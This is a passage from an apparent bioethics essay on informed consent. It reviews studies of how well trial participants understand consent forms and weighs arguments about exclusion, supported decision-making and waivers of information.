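
A patient who doesn't know whether a drug has been proven best is closer to the truth, however, than one who is certain that it has. Joffe and colleagues also sent the questions to the clinicians who had obtained the consent, and 61 answered. Only 46 percent of the clinicians agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to help future patients, compared with 75 percent of the patients. The clinicians may have had misconceptions too, as Joffe and colleagues suspected, or the question may have been a poor one. The question about the best treatment looks sounder, since 82 percent of the clinicians got it right.

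### Results for each kind of fact

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had joined trials or enrolled their children in them. They estimated how many people understood each part of what they had agreed to:

| What participants understood | Percent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
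| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8 | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7 | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7 | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0 | 65.0–81.3 |
| The study's purpose | 69.6 | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0 | 57.4–75.4 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1 | 53.7–73.4 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9 | 43.3–65.0 |
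| Placebo | 53.3 | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1 | 41.3–62.7 |

People best understood that they were free to refuse or leave, and least understood how the trial worked. Tam and colleagues also estimated that 62.4 percent had no therapeutic misconception, but they defined the term as not realizing that the treatment might fail. Someone could know that a drug might fail and still believe that her doctor had chosen it to suit her.

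According to *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, people often grasp randomization through analogies such as picking names out of a hat, but few fully understand why trials use it. For a volunteer deciding whether to join, knowing that chance will determine her treatment is probably more important than knowing why.

Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' comprehension over thirty years. They suggest that comprehension may already be as high as it can get, that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that their analysis may have been too weak to detect a change. *PLoS ONE* published an updated meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues in 2024 but later retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so the older figures remain the better guide.

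Understanding varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. The proportion who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent of rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 percent of one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial.

### Western Ethiopia and Romania

The results of recent studies vary just as widely. For *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* (2024), Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues interviewed 338 parents in western Ethiopia who had agreed to let their children join surveys of malnutrition. Only 26 percent knew the surveys were research. More than half thought they were part of the health service, and another fifth thought they were a health campaign. While 27 percent knew they were free to withdraw,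 55 percent believed they needed permission to do so.

Poor disclosure explains some of this. About a third of the parents said nobody had told them the purpose of the research, and 69 percent said they had heard nothing about risks. But 65 percent said they had been told the purpose, so at least 39 percent of the whole group had been told and still didn't know they were in research. Either they misunderstood, or the researchers described a survey of children's nutrition without making clear that it was research.

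*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 275 adults in Romania understood a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, using eight multiple-choice questions. The average score was 6.81 out of 8. Depending on the question, between 65 and 95 percent answered correctly, and they had more trouble with the consequences of refusing than with the procedure's purpose or risks.

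The Romanian result shows that people can follow a clear text under good conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of what patients understand. Tănase and colleagues recruited people through Facebook, WhatsApp and email, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The participants' average age was 32, most had been to university, and none were ill or about to have the procedure. The Ethiopian parents, by contrast, were remembering a real request made in an area of armed conflict, and more than a quarter said they had felt pressured to agree.

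### How testing affects the score

Consent depends on what someone understands when they give it, but researchers often test that understanding much later. In the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, testing took place anywhere from before consent to five years afterwards. The Americans who did so well on questions about randomization took the test before they signed. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less able to name a risk, but the delay made no clear difference to most other items, so forgetting only partly explains low scores.

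Measured understanding also depends on whether people have to produce an answer or only recognize one. Tam and colleagues found lower scores on a study's purpose, its voluntariness and the freedom to withdraw when researchers asked open-ended questions. This could be because closed questions let people guess, since someone who knows nothing will get about half of true-or-false questions right by guessing. But open-ended questions also lower the scores of people who understand something and can't put it into words.

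All but one of the questionnaires in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested memory of the form. The exception let neurology patients in Italy look up the answers. Even then, the share of correct answers about the study's benefits ranged from about 35 to 97 percent, depending on whether patients found the right passage. A patient who has forgotten a side effect but knows where to look it up is in a better position than her score suggests, provided she knew about it when she signed.

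Some wrong answers come from the wording of the question. Joffe and colleagues asked patients whether all the treatments "in my clinical trial" were standard. Among patients in randomized trials, those receiving the standard treatment were more likely to say yes, probably because they thought the question was about their own treatment. A patient can misread a question in this way and answer it wrongly even though she understands her situation. Correcting for this misreading made little difference to the survey's main results.

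Interviews can uncover mistakes that a questionnaire would miss. In *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, Iseselo and Tarimo (2024) interviewed 20 women in Tanzania who, a year earlier, had joined a group preparing for an HIV vaccine trial. The women could explain why the staff tested them for HIV and pregnancy. Some were vague about how long the study would last, and some spoke as if the vaccine would eradicate HIV. A woman who expected this could still have answered correctly on a multiple-choice test that the trial was about a vaccine.

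There is no agreed score for adequate understanding. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 people who had joined trials while having a heart attack. It classed scores above 70 percent as adequate and scores from 41 to 70 percent as partial, but acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. It also gave half marks for "don't know", so a patient who gave that answer to every question would score 50 percent and be classed as having partial understanding.

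Asking people whether they understand gives a doctor only weak evidence that they do, and is no substitute for testing them. Of the Argentine patients, 51 percent rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14 percent scored high on the test. In Joffe and colleagues' survey and in the Romanian study, people who felt better informed tended to score higher, but the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

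### What helps people understand

Better consent forms help people understand them. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues simplified the 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug into versions of 14 and 3 pages. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms and then answer 14 questions without looking back at it.

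| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Identified the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form answered about two more questions correctly than readers of the long one, and were more than twice as likely to know the most common risk. Length can't be the whole explanation, because readers of the short form did no better overall than readers of the long one. The short and medium forms both used plainer words and tables, but the short one probably cut too much. Readers of the long form felt almost as well informed as the others, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

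The readers were healthy people imagining they were patients, and they knew Emanuel and colleagues would test them. Real patients might do better because they have more at stake and can ask questions, or they might do worse because they are frightened. Even with the best form, almost a third of readers got the most common risk wrong.

Talking for longer seems to help too. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomized trials of 54 ways to improve comprehension. According to Tam and colleagues' summary, better forms and longer discussions produced significant gains, but multimedia did not. In Joffe and colleagues' survey, the length of the discussion made no clear difference, but patients who hadn't signed at the first meeting scored about 3 points higher out of 100, and those who had a nurse present scored 2.5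 points higher. Those differences are small and may partly reflect the kinds of patients who took their time or had a nurse with them.

Another approach is to ask people to explain the study back, or to quiz them and go over their mistakes. This at least shows the researcher what needs explaining again, but it doesn't always work. In a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt of consent to storing samples for research, a third of potential participants still didn't understand everything an expert panel considered necessary, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test.

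AI assistants could give each patient as much time as she wants, but researchers have mostly studied the text these assistants produce. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* and classed only three as randomized trials. In one trial, patients who used an AI tool understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients whose physicians led the consent process. In another, of counselling before vasectomy, clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 with AI and 6.7 without it. The second result is weaker evidence because it records the impressions of clinicians, who may have known which patients had used the AI.

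AI can make forms easier to read. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 cut the median reading level of forms from 15 American medical centres from about grade 14 to grade 9. But when researchers in Korea used AI to edit a form for liver surgery, reviewers thought the edited form described the risks less well than the original. None of the review's studies of documents showed that patients understood more. Most of this research used versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

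### From test scores to valid consent

Millum and Bromwich observe that trials have continued much as before despite decades of poor results on tests of participants' understanding. If researchers believed that misunderstanding makes consent invalid, one would expect an outcry. The lack of one may mean that they don't believe this, but they might also stay quiet because stopping the trials would mean giving up too much. Whether low scores show that consent is invalid depends on which facts a person has to understand.

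On the understanding-required view, a volunteer must understand all the material facts, but the pooled figures count correct answers to each question separately. If 75 percent of volunteers understand each of four facts, the proportion who understand all four could be anywhere from zero to 75 percent, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If randomization is material, then by these figures roughly half of the participants in randomized trials haven't given valid consent on this view.

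The main-risks view is harder to test with these data, because few of the questions are specifically about the most serious risks. A volunteer who can name one risk might name headaches and not know about strokes. Joffe and colleagues' question about added risk could instead underestimate what patients know, because a patient who expects standard chemotherapy to be dreadful might think the trial is no worse, even though she knows the experimental drug could kill her.

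The minimal-understanding view requires people to know what others will do to them, but researchers seldom ask whether they know this. When Tiruneh and colleagues asked, 40 of the 160 parents whose children had given biological specimens said nobody had told them that specimens would be required. If these parents remembered correctly and didn't know from another source, their consent to the surveys didn't cover the specimens under any of the four views.

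On the fair-disclosure view, low scores don't by themselves make consent invalid, since a person can fail a test after an excellent explanation. Joffe and colleagues didn't observe the consent discussions, so they couldn't tell whether the clinicians had explained badly or the patients had forgotten. Emanuel and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that the disclosure was at fault. If rewriting a form more than doubles the number of people who know a drug's most common risk, the original form didn't give readers a fair chance to learn it.

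Test scores also don't show whether a mistake affected anyone's decision. A 1998 review, summarized in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, found that people given more information and more time to think tend to be less willing to join trials. In Emanuel and colleagues' experiment, 29 percent of those who read the long form said they would probably join, compared with 19 percent of those who read either of the clearer ones, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Extra detail might put some people off by tiring or alarming them, but some volunteers may join only because they have misunderstood, which an average score wouldn't reveal.

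## Whether requiring understanding excludes competent people

If valid consent requires understanding, a researcher who discovers that a volunteer has misunderstood a trial can't simply take his signature. She has to explain the trial again, and if that doesn't work she has to turn him away. Critics think this shows that the requirement is wrong. Their argument goes like this:

1. Valid consent requires adequate understanding.
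2. Many competent adults don't reach adequate understanding, even after a good explanation.
3. Doctors and researchers may not go ahead without valid consent.
4. So they must turn many competent adults away from treatment or research that those adults want.
5. Turning them away is disrespectful.
6. So valid consent doesn't require adequate understanding.

The final step needs more support, because a condition of valid consent can keep people from things they want and still be correct. For example, the competence requirement sometimes stops a confused patient from authorizing an operation he is asking for, but few people reject the requirement for that reason.

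The argument works better as a criticism of the usual reason for requiring understanding. Faden and Beauchamp require it out of respect for autonomy. But if the requirement leads researchers to overrule the choices of capable adults, it undermines autonomy, as Miller and Wertheimer said of their depression trial. This criticism is harder to dismiss than Sreenivasan's complaint about lost research, because the volunteers themselves have grounds to complain.

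### How much depends on the pass mark

Whether many adults fall short depends on how much they have to understand. Suppose a volunteer for a drug trial has to grasp twelve facts, and she has a 90 percent chance of grasping each one, independently of the others. She has about a 28 percent chance of grasping all twelve and about an 89 percent chance of grasping at least ten. A researcher who requires all twelve will therefore turn away most volunteers like her, while one who allows two mistakes will turn away about one in nine.

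| Facts needed to pass | Chance of passing at 90% per fact | Chance of passing at 80% per fact |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 28% | 7% |
| At least 11 | 66% | 27% |
| At least 10 | 89% | 56% |
| At least 9 | 97% | 79% |

The last column is for a volunteer who has an 80 percent chance of grasping each fact, perhaps because he reads less well or is working in a second language. She is only slightly more likely to pass than he is if the pass mark is nine, but four times as likely if it is twelve. A stricter mark excludes more people and magnifies a modest difference between groups.

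Real mistakes tend to cluster, since someone who misunderstands one page often misunderstands the next. This narrows the gap between the number of people who pass under a strict mark and the number who pass under a lenient one. Another fault of counting correct answers is that it treats every fact as equally important. A volunteer who missed two minor side effects gets the same score as one who missed the risk of death and the existence of other treatments.

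### Experts who wouldn't apply their own standard

A biobank stores blood or tissue, along with health information, for future research. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring understanding of "understanding"*, describe a panel of experts who set a standard for biobank consent and then had to confront its consequences. The panel included ethicists, people who worked with biobanks, and people chosen to represent participants. Over three rounds of questions, at least 70 percent of the panel agreed on a list of points that a person must understand for consent to be valid.

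The research team made the list into a quiz and gave it to a national sample of American adults who had just read a consent form. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and answered another question on the same topic. About a third still hadn't got everything right.

Beskow and Weinfurt then told the panel how many people had failed each item twice, and asked what should happen to those people. For several items the panel had called essential, more than 30 percent of the experts now said these people should be allowed to enrol anyway. One expert said afterwards that they had "all kinda backed down."

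About half the panel gave interviews. More than three-quarters of those interviewed still wanted a defined set of facts that participants must understand, but about a third of these supporters would have enrolled people who didn't understand them. Overall, about half of the interviewees would have enrolled such people. All the interviewees thought understanding mattered more for a late-stage cancer trial than for a biobank, yet nearly all kept the same opinion about whether failing to understand should have consequences. Official rules list what a consent form should cover, but *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a Ugandan study, notes that they give little guidance on what to do when someone fails to understand it.

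The figure of one third is easy to misread. The pass mark was 100 percent, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*, the published version of the quiz, has 21 items. If everyone had a 98 percent chance of eventually getting each item right, independently of the others, only about 65 percent would get all 21. So a failure rate of a third could come from people who understood almost everything. (Some probably understood much less, because mistakes cluster.)

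The quiz can also pass people who do not understand the form. Each item has two versions, one true and one false, and people who get the first wrong are given the second. Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore have a perfect score by the second try without reading the form.

The quiz would probably shut out less than a third of real volunteers. Millum and Bromwich describe the third who would fail as willing to participate, but the survey sampled English-speaking adults in general, not people trying to join a biobank. *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (Beskow, Lin and colleagues, 2017), which reports the survey, also found that people with higher scores were more willing to take part.

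The panel's retreat doesn't show that understanding isn't required, because people may need to know a fact even if many of them fail to grasp it. If a third of patients didn't realize that an operation could kill them, nobody would drop the risk of death from the list of things patients must understand. A few of the experts made this point, and thought the data showed only which topics needed a better explanation.

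A more charitable reading is that the data helped the experts judge better which facts people must understand to take part. It is easy to call a fact essential when you imagine that everyone will understand it. One expert described looking at an item that many people had missed and thinking, "Would I bounce them out of the study for not knowing this?" For some items the answer was plainly no, which suggests that the original list included facts that researchers should tell people but that people don't need to know.

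### Requiring less

The most direct reply is to keep the requirement that consent involve adequate understanding but to require less of it. The panel's list included the fact that American law forbids some kinds of genetic discrimination. One ethicist was happy to enrol people who couldn't explain this, and had never liked having to put it in the form. Another expert thought people didn't need to remember the contact details, since they would have them in print. But an ethicist who would generally let people enrol despite wrong answers said of the blood draw that you probably shouldn't put a needle in someone who doesn't understand that you're going to.

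Millum and Bromwich use their own view to explain the experts' reluctance. People who know that the biobank will take and keep their blood have understood enough to permit it. Because the research carries little risk, what they have missed is unlikely to lead them into a very bad decision, so the separate duty to help them choose well doesn't require turning them away either. Dougherty's main-risks view gives a similar result for a biobank. The main risk is that someone could get access to private information, and a person who knows this can probably give valid consent without knowing the details of how the biobank protects it.

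The danger in lowering the threshold is that we may do it only to let more people pass. If 70 percent of people pass a test and we make it easier until 95 percent pass, we have solved the problem of exclusion only by changing the definition of adequate understanding. Millum and Bromwich's view and Dougherty's both avoid this, because each justifies its threshold on grounds other than how many people reach it.

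People would still disagree about the details. One expert thought that enrolling someone who didn't know she could withdraw would flagrantly violate the purpose of consent, however low the risk. Another thought it was enough for people to know they could withdraw, even if they didn't know that the biobank couldn't recall samples it had already given to researchers.

It also matters whether a person lacks a fact or is relying on a false belief, though a quiz would mark both as wrong. A volunteer who can't list a biobank's privacy protections only lacks information, but one who joins because he thinks his privacy is absolutely guaranteed might decide differently if he learned the truth. One of the experts would have screened out the second volunteer, which seems right, at least until someone has corrected him.

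People can give a wrong answer on a comprehension test without misunderstanding anything. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* reports that people who answered 15 questions about a biobank scored between 10 and 15, with an average of 13. Several were marked wrong on the question about personal health benefits because they insisted, reasonably, that hearing about a serious, treatable condition would be a benefit. A pass mark of 10 would have excluded no one, but requiring a perfect score would have excluded some people for disagreeing with the examiner about what counts as a benefit.

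### Treating understanding as a goal

Some of the experts wanted a threshold for understanding but would have enrolled people who missed it. These positions are inconsistent if understanding a fact is a condition of valid consent, and one of the experts admitted to being troubled by this. Beskow and Weinfurt suggest treating understanding as an aspiration instead, as Sreenivasan does.

Their article appeared with thirteen commentaries, with titles ranging from *Ignorance Isn't Bliss* to *Rejecting "Understanding"*. In an accompanying editorial, *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)*, Wieten, Blythe and Magnus defend understanding as a goal. They think consent is valuable partly because it treats participants as people worth explaining things to, even if the explanation fails. They trace the idea to Henry Beecher, the physician whose 1966 paper exposed unethical experiments.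 Beecher doubted that fully informed consent was obtainable but called it "a goal toward which one must strive", and he put more trust in a conscientious investigator than in consent.

This is a good account of why explaining is worthwhile even when it only partly succeeds. It is less helpful to a researcher who has explained a study three times to a man who still thinks it is a treatment for his diabetes. She has to decide whether to take his blood, and an aspiration gives her no basis for deciding. Beecher's reliance on conscientious investigators is not very reassuring either, because respected investigators conducted many of the experiments he described.

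One member of the panel objected to testing understanding because nobody does it elsewhere in medicine. Thaddeus Mason Pope, in the commentary *Informed Consent Requires Understanding*, agrees that research and treatment should match but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the question of thresholds matters even more in treatment. However, extending thresholds to treatment would make the exclusion argument much more pressing, because people usually lose little when a biobank turns them away but may lose the use of a knee when a surgeon does.

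### Explaining better

Another reply is to accept the requirement but deny that many competent adults would fail it after a good explanation. The biobank survey is weak evidence that they would. People read a form online, and when they made a mistake, the remedy was to reread the same passage, with nobody there to answer questions or rephrase it. One of the experts objected that the value of a second attempt depends on whether the person explaining can put the idea another way.

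Most consent forms explain studies poorly. Emanuel and colleagues report that the average form is written at an eleventh-grade reading level, while 54 percent of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, an average of 26 percent of adults have similarly limited literacy. If these people don't understand an eleventh-grade form, that is only weak evidence that they couldn't understand the study if it were explained more simply.

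Simpler forms are worthwhile, but they may be least helpful to the people whom a threshold would exclude. The better of Emanuel and colleagues' rewritten forms raised the average score but didn't improve understanding among less educated and minority readers. In the biobank survey, Beskow and colleagues found no significant benefit from a simplified form for people with the least education. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports a median score of 13 out of 16 with either form in START, a large HIV treatment trial.

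Reviewing mistakes seems more promising. In the biobank survey it raised scores at every level of education, although the least educated group still had difficulty. Talking to someone may help more. Katie Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net on a study in Haiti in which a Haitian social worker gave some participants a longer explanation and used visual props. Eighty percent of them passed a test on a complex consent form. Daniel Fitzgerald, who led the study, concluded that people in a poorer country can understand such a form if researchers take enough care, but that the usual single meeting might not be sufficient.

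The same goes for language barriers. A Creole speaker who can't follow a French form, or a Spanish speaker who can't follow an English one, needs an interpreter. If a hospital declines to find one and then turns him away because he hasn't understood, the lack of an interpreter has excluded him, not the requirement of understanding.

A few of the experts trusted explanation so much that they concluded that anyone who still doesn't understand after a patient, skilful attempt must lack the capacity to consent. If they were right, requiring understanding would exclude no competent adults. But capable people also fail to understand because they are bored, frightened, embarrassed to ask, or sure that they already know. It would be absurd to infer from the quiz that a third of American adults lack the capacity to decide whether to give blood to a biobank. And if doctors treated every persistent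 mistake as incapacity, people with little education could lose the right to make the decision at all, as well as a place in a study.

Better explanations also take time, which costs money. One expert imagined that a biobank might recruit only half as many people if it spent its budget on reviewing the consent form with them. Another pointed out that repeated testing makes people feel put on the spot. Both concerns support Bromwich and Rid's proposal to reserve the most thorough checks for studies in which a misunderstanding could do real harm.

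### Supporting the person's decision

Disability-rights writers have extended the idea of explaining better into supported decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities. A supporter helps the person make and express their own decision, whereas older systems would appoint a guardian to make it for them. The supporter might be a sister or a friend who goes over the options on several days, takes the person to see the ward, or tells the doctor what a particular gesture usually means.

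Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further, saying that a state may not deny someone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills, whether real or perceived. It also said that if nobody can establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on a judgment of their best interests.

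Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, in a 2010 paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, argue that a person's capability to decide depends on both their own abilities and the support and accommodation they receive. On their account, a man who doesn't understand a form alone but understands it with his sister's help is capable of deciding, just as a person who needs glasses is capable of reading. *Impossible-to-comprehend Forms 'Make a Sham of Informed Consent'*, from the trade publisher Relias Media, mentions a form with pictures that made more sense to patients with aphasia, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. Such patients may understand a choice well but fail any test that consists of sentences.

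So far this challenges only the premise that competent people will fail to meet the requirement. Cases in which the supporter does some of the thinking are harder. The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a supporter's reasoning to a prosthetic limb, which can do part of the work of a missing arm while the action remains the wearer's own. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability knows that a surgeon will operate on his knee, that it will hurt for some weeks, and that there is a small chance of a serious complication. He can't compare the probabilities, so he asks his sister to do it, and she tells him which option fits what he cares about.

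His consent is clearly valid on the minimal-understanding view, and probably valid on the main-risks view too, since he knows there is a serious risk. Faden and Beauchamp could object that he doesn't substantially understand what he is authorizing. But many patients without disabilities leave the same comparison to a relative who is a nurse, and it would be unfair to hold him to a stricter standard than them.

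The comparison with a limb is imperfect because a prosthetic arm has no preferences of its own, while the sister may want him home quickly or be tired of hearing about his knee. If she slants the facts to get the answer she wants, she controls his decision much as a dishonest researcher would, and a doctor who sees only an agreeable patient may not notice. Support therefore needs some check on the supporter, and that check must be stronger when the person understands less on his own.

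Equal legal capacity also doesn't settle whether a consent is morally valid. The law might have good reason to recognize the signature of everyone with an intellectual disability, because when it hasn't, guardians and institutions have long decided for them. But a particular person could still have signed without knowing that a needle was involved, and using the needle could have wronged him.

### Going ahead on other grounds

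Defenders can also say that doctors may sometimes treat patients without valid consent. Dougherty's medic may rescue the refugee in the refugee's own interests, and a hospital could treat a patient on similar grounds if she wants an operation, would benefit from it, and can't grasp its risks despite every reasonable effort. The requirement of understanding then wouldn't stop her from getting the operation.

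This reply is good enough for many cases of treatment, but it has a problem that its supporters tend to overlook. The patient asked for the operation as someone entitled to decide, but she gets it because a doctor has concluded that it would be good for her. If he had concluded otherwise, her agreement would not have been enough. For a competent adult, that is close to the disrespect the critics complained about. It helps if the doctor gives her values a great deal of weight and treats her refusal as a reason to stop, but he still makes the final judgment.

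The reply mostly fails in research, where procedures are often not for the volunteer's benefit. Some volunteers may have an interest in contributing to science, but a volunteer who doesn't understand that she is contributing can't be pursuing that interest by joining.

### Exclusion as protection

The remaining reply accepts that some people will be turned away but denies that this is disrespectful. It can be respectful to refuse an offer made by mistake. A friend who won't buy your painting for ten pounds because you clearly don't know its value isn't insulting you. One expert who would have excluded people said, "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something." Researchers have often exploited people who didn't know what was happening to them, as in Brooklyn and Tuskegee. A rule that makes consent without understanding useless to researchers removes the temptation to do this.

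Requiring understanding also gives researchers a reason to explain their studies well, since they can't recruit anyone who hasn't understood. But it can have the opposite effect if they can easily turn people away. A biobank with thousands of applicants could keep a confusing consent form, enrol those who pass a comprehension quiz, and lose nothing by rejecting the rest. To protect people, the rule would have to make researchers seriously try to explain the study before excluding anyone.

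The strength of the reply depends on what exclusion protects people from. The reply is convincing for a first trial of a brain implant, where someone who misunderstood could be badly hurt for other people's benefit. It is much less convincing for a biobank, where the worst likely outcome is a breach of privacy, which the person may be content to risk.

Exclusion also harms people outside the trial. Emanuel and colleagues note that trial participants already tend to be better educated than average. If a strict test excluded even more people with little schooling, doctors would know less about how drugs work in similar patients. This doesn't make anyone's consent valid, but a rule that protects volunteers with little schooling may also harm patients like them.

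### Which requirement the argument defeats

The exclusion argument is strong against the standard view. Some capable adults will miss something on a long list of disclosures even when it is explained well, and turning them away for not knowing about a law on genetic discrimination would be disrespectful. The only replies that answer the argument do so by shortening the list, which amounts to giving up the standard view.

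The argument quickly gets weaker as the list of facts people must understand gets shorter, and a requirement isn't mistaken just because some competent adult fails it. The minimal-understanding view also excludes people, such as a volunteer who signs a biobank's form without realizing that anyone will take his blood. Even Sreenivasan would not let the researcher proceed with him. Nearly everyone is therefore willing to turn away some competent people for not understanding, but they disagree about which facts a person must understand.

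How many people the main-risks view excludes depends on how many competent adults still miss a grave risk after someone has explained it to them in person, in their own language, more than once. We can't get that number from the biobank research, because joining a biobank carries no grave risks and people who made mistakes were only given the chance to reread. If the number is small, as the study in Haiti gives some reason to hope, the main-risks view excludes few people, and only from things that could badly hurt them. Faden and Beauchamp's requirement of substantial understanding is in a weaker position. They don't ask for complete understanding, so the argument doesn't refute them outright, but each further fact they count as material adds to the number of capable people whose decisions they would have to set aside.

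## Consent to what one chose not to learn or could not know

A competent patient tells her surgeon, "Don't tell me the details, just go ahead." She is waiving information, which means choosing not to receive or take in facts she is entitled to. Ellen made much the same choice when she signed for her knee surgery without reading the form. The usual defence of such waivers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a patient has a right to be informed but no duty to be. If the right exists to serve her autonomy, she should be able to waive it autonomously.

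### The waiver dilemma

Sreenivasan argues that nobody can accept waivers and also hold that valid consent requires understanding. He put the argument to a conference in 2016, and later to an audience in Oxford, under the title "Waiver or Understanding?" It concerns two claims about joining a clinical trial:

- valid consent requires a volunteer to understand the standard disclosure;
- a volunteer may waive the disclosure and still join.

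A volunteer who waives the disclosure won't understand the information in it, unless she already knows it. If valid consent requires understanding, she can't waive the disclosure and still join the trial. A right to join without the disclosure and a requirement of understanding are compatible only if they apply to different facts. For example, a volunteer might be free not to hear about minor side effects but still have to understand the risk of death.

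Sreenivasan describes three people who might reasonably want to join a trial without hearing everything about it. The first knows that too much information leads people to decide badly, and she wants only the facts that matter to her, which may differ from those that matter to an ethics board. In a survey by Beskow and Weinfurt, he reports, 95 percent of board members thought it extremely important to tell biobank participants that they could withdraw, while only 58 percent of participants rated this as very important. The second is dying, and the trial is her last chance of an effective treatment. She has decided to join and fears that the figures on risk would scare her out of it. The third, an altruist who wants to advance science, has the same fear. Sreenivasan compares these last two to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act on what the Sirens' song made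 him want.

His main argument is addressed to people who base informed consent on autonomy. He says that waiving information is an exercise of autonomy, because it lets a person choose the conditions under which she will decide. Her later choice to join may be less autonomous, but people can autonomously accept a limited future loss of autonomy, though he grants that this doesn't extend to selling oneself into slavery. He adds that denying her the waiver would force her to hear the disclosure or lose her place, which nobody can justify by appeal to autonomy. So autonomy supports the waiver, and since the waiver is incompatible with requiring understanding, autonomy can't also support that requirement.

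"Force" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A driving school that requires an eye test doesn't force anyone to have one. But the word fits the dying woman's case better, because she would lose her last chance of treatment if she refused to listen.

The same value can support both a requirement and an exception to it. An American defendant can usually waive a jury, and a judge alone can then validly convict him. That doesn't mean a court may do without a jury when the defendant hasn't waived his right to one. Similarly, someone who bases informed consent on autonomy could say that valid consent requires either understanding or a knowing waiver.

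Sreenivasan could answer that this concedes his point, because understanding is then no longer strictly necessary. That is true, but the concession is small, because most people who misunderstand trials haven't waived anything. The depression patients who thought their doctor was choosing their drug had not decided to remain ignorant of how the trial worked, because they thought they already knew. The waiver argument therefore doesn't apply to the therapeutic misconception, the subject of his earlier attack on the standard view.

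Crisp, who heard the Oxford lecture, suggests that defenders of the orthodox view could also resist the argument by rejecting Sreenivasan's notion of autonomy, and that different conceptions of autonomy may be worth having for different purposes. Taylor offers another response. He thinks concern for consent itself, rather than for autonomy, justifies giving patients information.

Sreenivasan has arguments for these people too. One is that it is good to let people choose, since they usually know their own interests best. Another is that a waiver lets each person cut down a disclosure form that contains far more than most people want. The forms are this long because regulators usually require whatever a reasonable person would want to know, as doctors can't find out in advance what each patient wants. This second argument is a good one for letting people skip parts of a long form, but a much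 weaker one for letting them skip a serious risk of death, which nearly everyone would want on the form.

### What a waiver must itself be informed by

Sreenivasan accepts that a waiver may have to be informed. The dying woman might have to know that the trial has a particular balance of risks and benefits, and that she won't learn what it is. But she wouldn't have to know the balance itself, so informing her about the waiver needn't defeat its purpose.

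His comparison with Ulysses suggests that she should know more than this. Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew that the Sirens lured sailors to their deaths. A woman who doesn't want to hear the percentages is in a similar position if she knows that the drug could kill her sooner than her disease, but not if she knows only that there is some balance of risks and benefits. Her doctor could tell her in one sentence that the drug might shorten her life, and then ask whether she still wants him to stop there.

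Even then, her fear that the figures would change her mind could mean that she has settled what she wants and is protecting her decision from a moment of panic. It could also mean that she suspects, perhaps rightly, that the figures are a good reason not to join. A doctor can't easily tell which. He has more reason to worry about the altruist, because researchers stand to gain if volunteers don't ask about risks, and they might start encouraging people not to.

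The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that waivers are easier to accept when people can take them back, as with the condition "unless I ask to resume full disclosure". It contrasts such waivers with giving up rights that people perhaps can't waive at all, such as the right to leave a trial.

### Taking responsibility for not knowing

Dougherty, who credits Sreenivasan's lecture with showing him the importance of waivers, gives a more limited account of when consent is valid despite chosen ignorance. His Voluntary Ignorance Principle concerns facts that the consent-receiver has a duty to disclose to help the consent-giver decide. For some of these facts, if the consent-receiver has fulfilled that duty and the consent-giver chooses not to learn from the disclosure, his ignorance doesn't invalidate his consent.

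The reason is that he is responsible for his own ignorance, like the pedestrian who ignores the warning signs around the hazardous waste.

The patient who says "don't tell me" is slightly different, because she stops the surgeon from disclosing anything. But Dougherty says that someone who agrees to a surprise releases the other person from the duty to reveal it, and the patient could release her surgeon in the same way.

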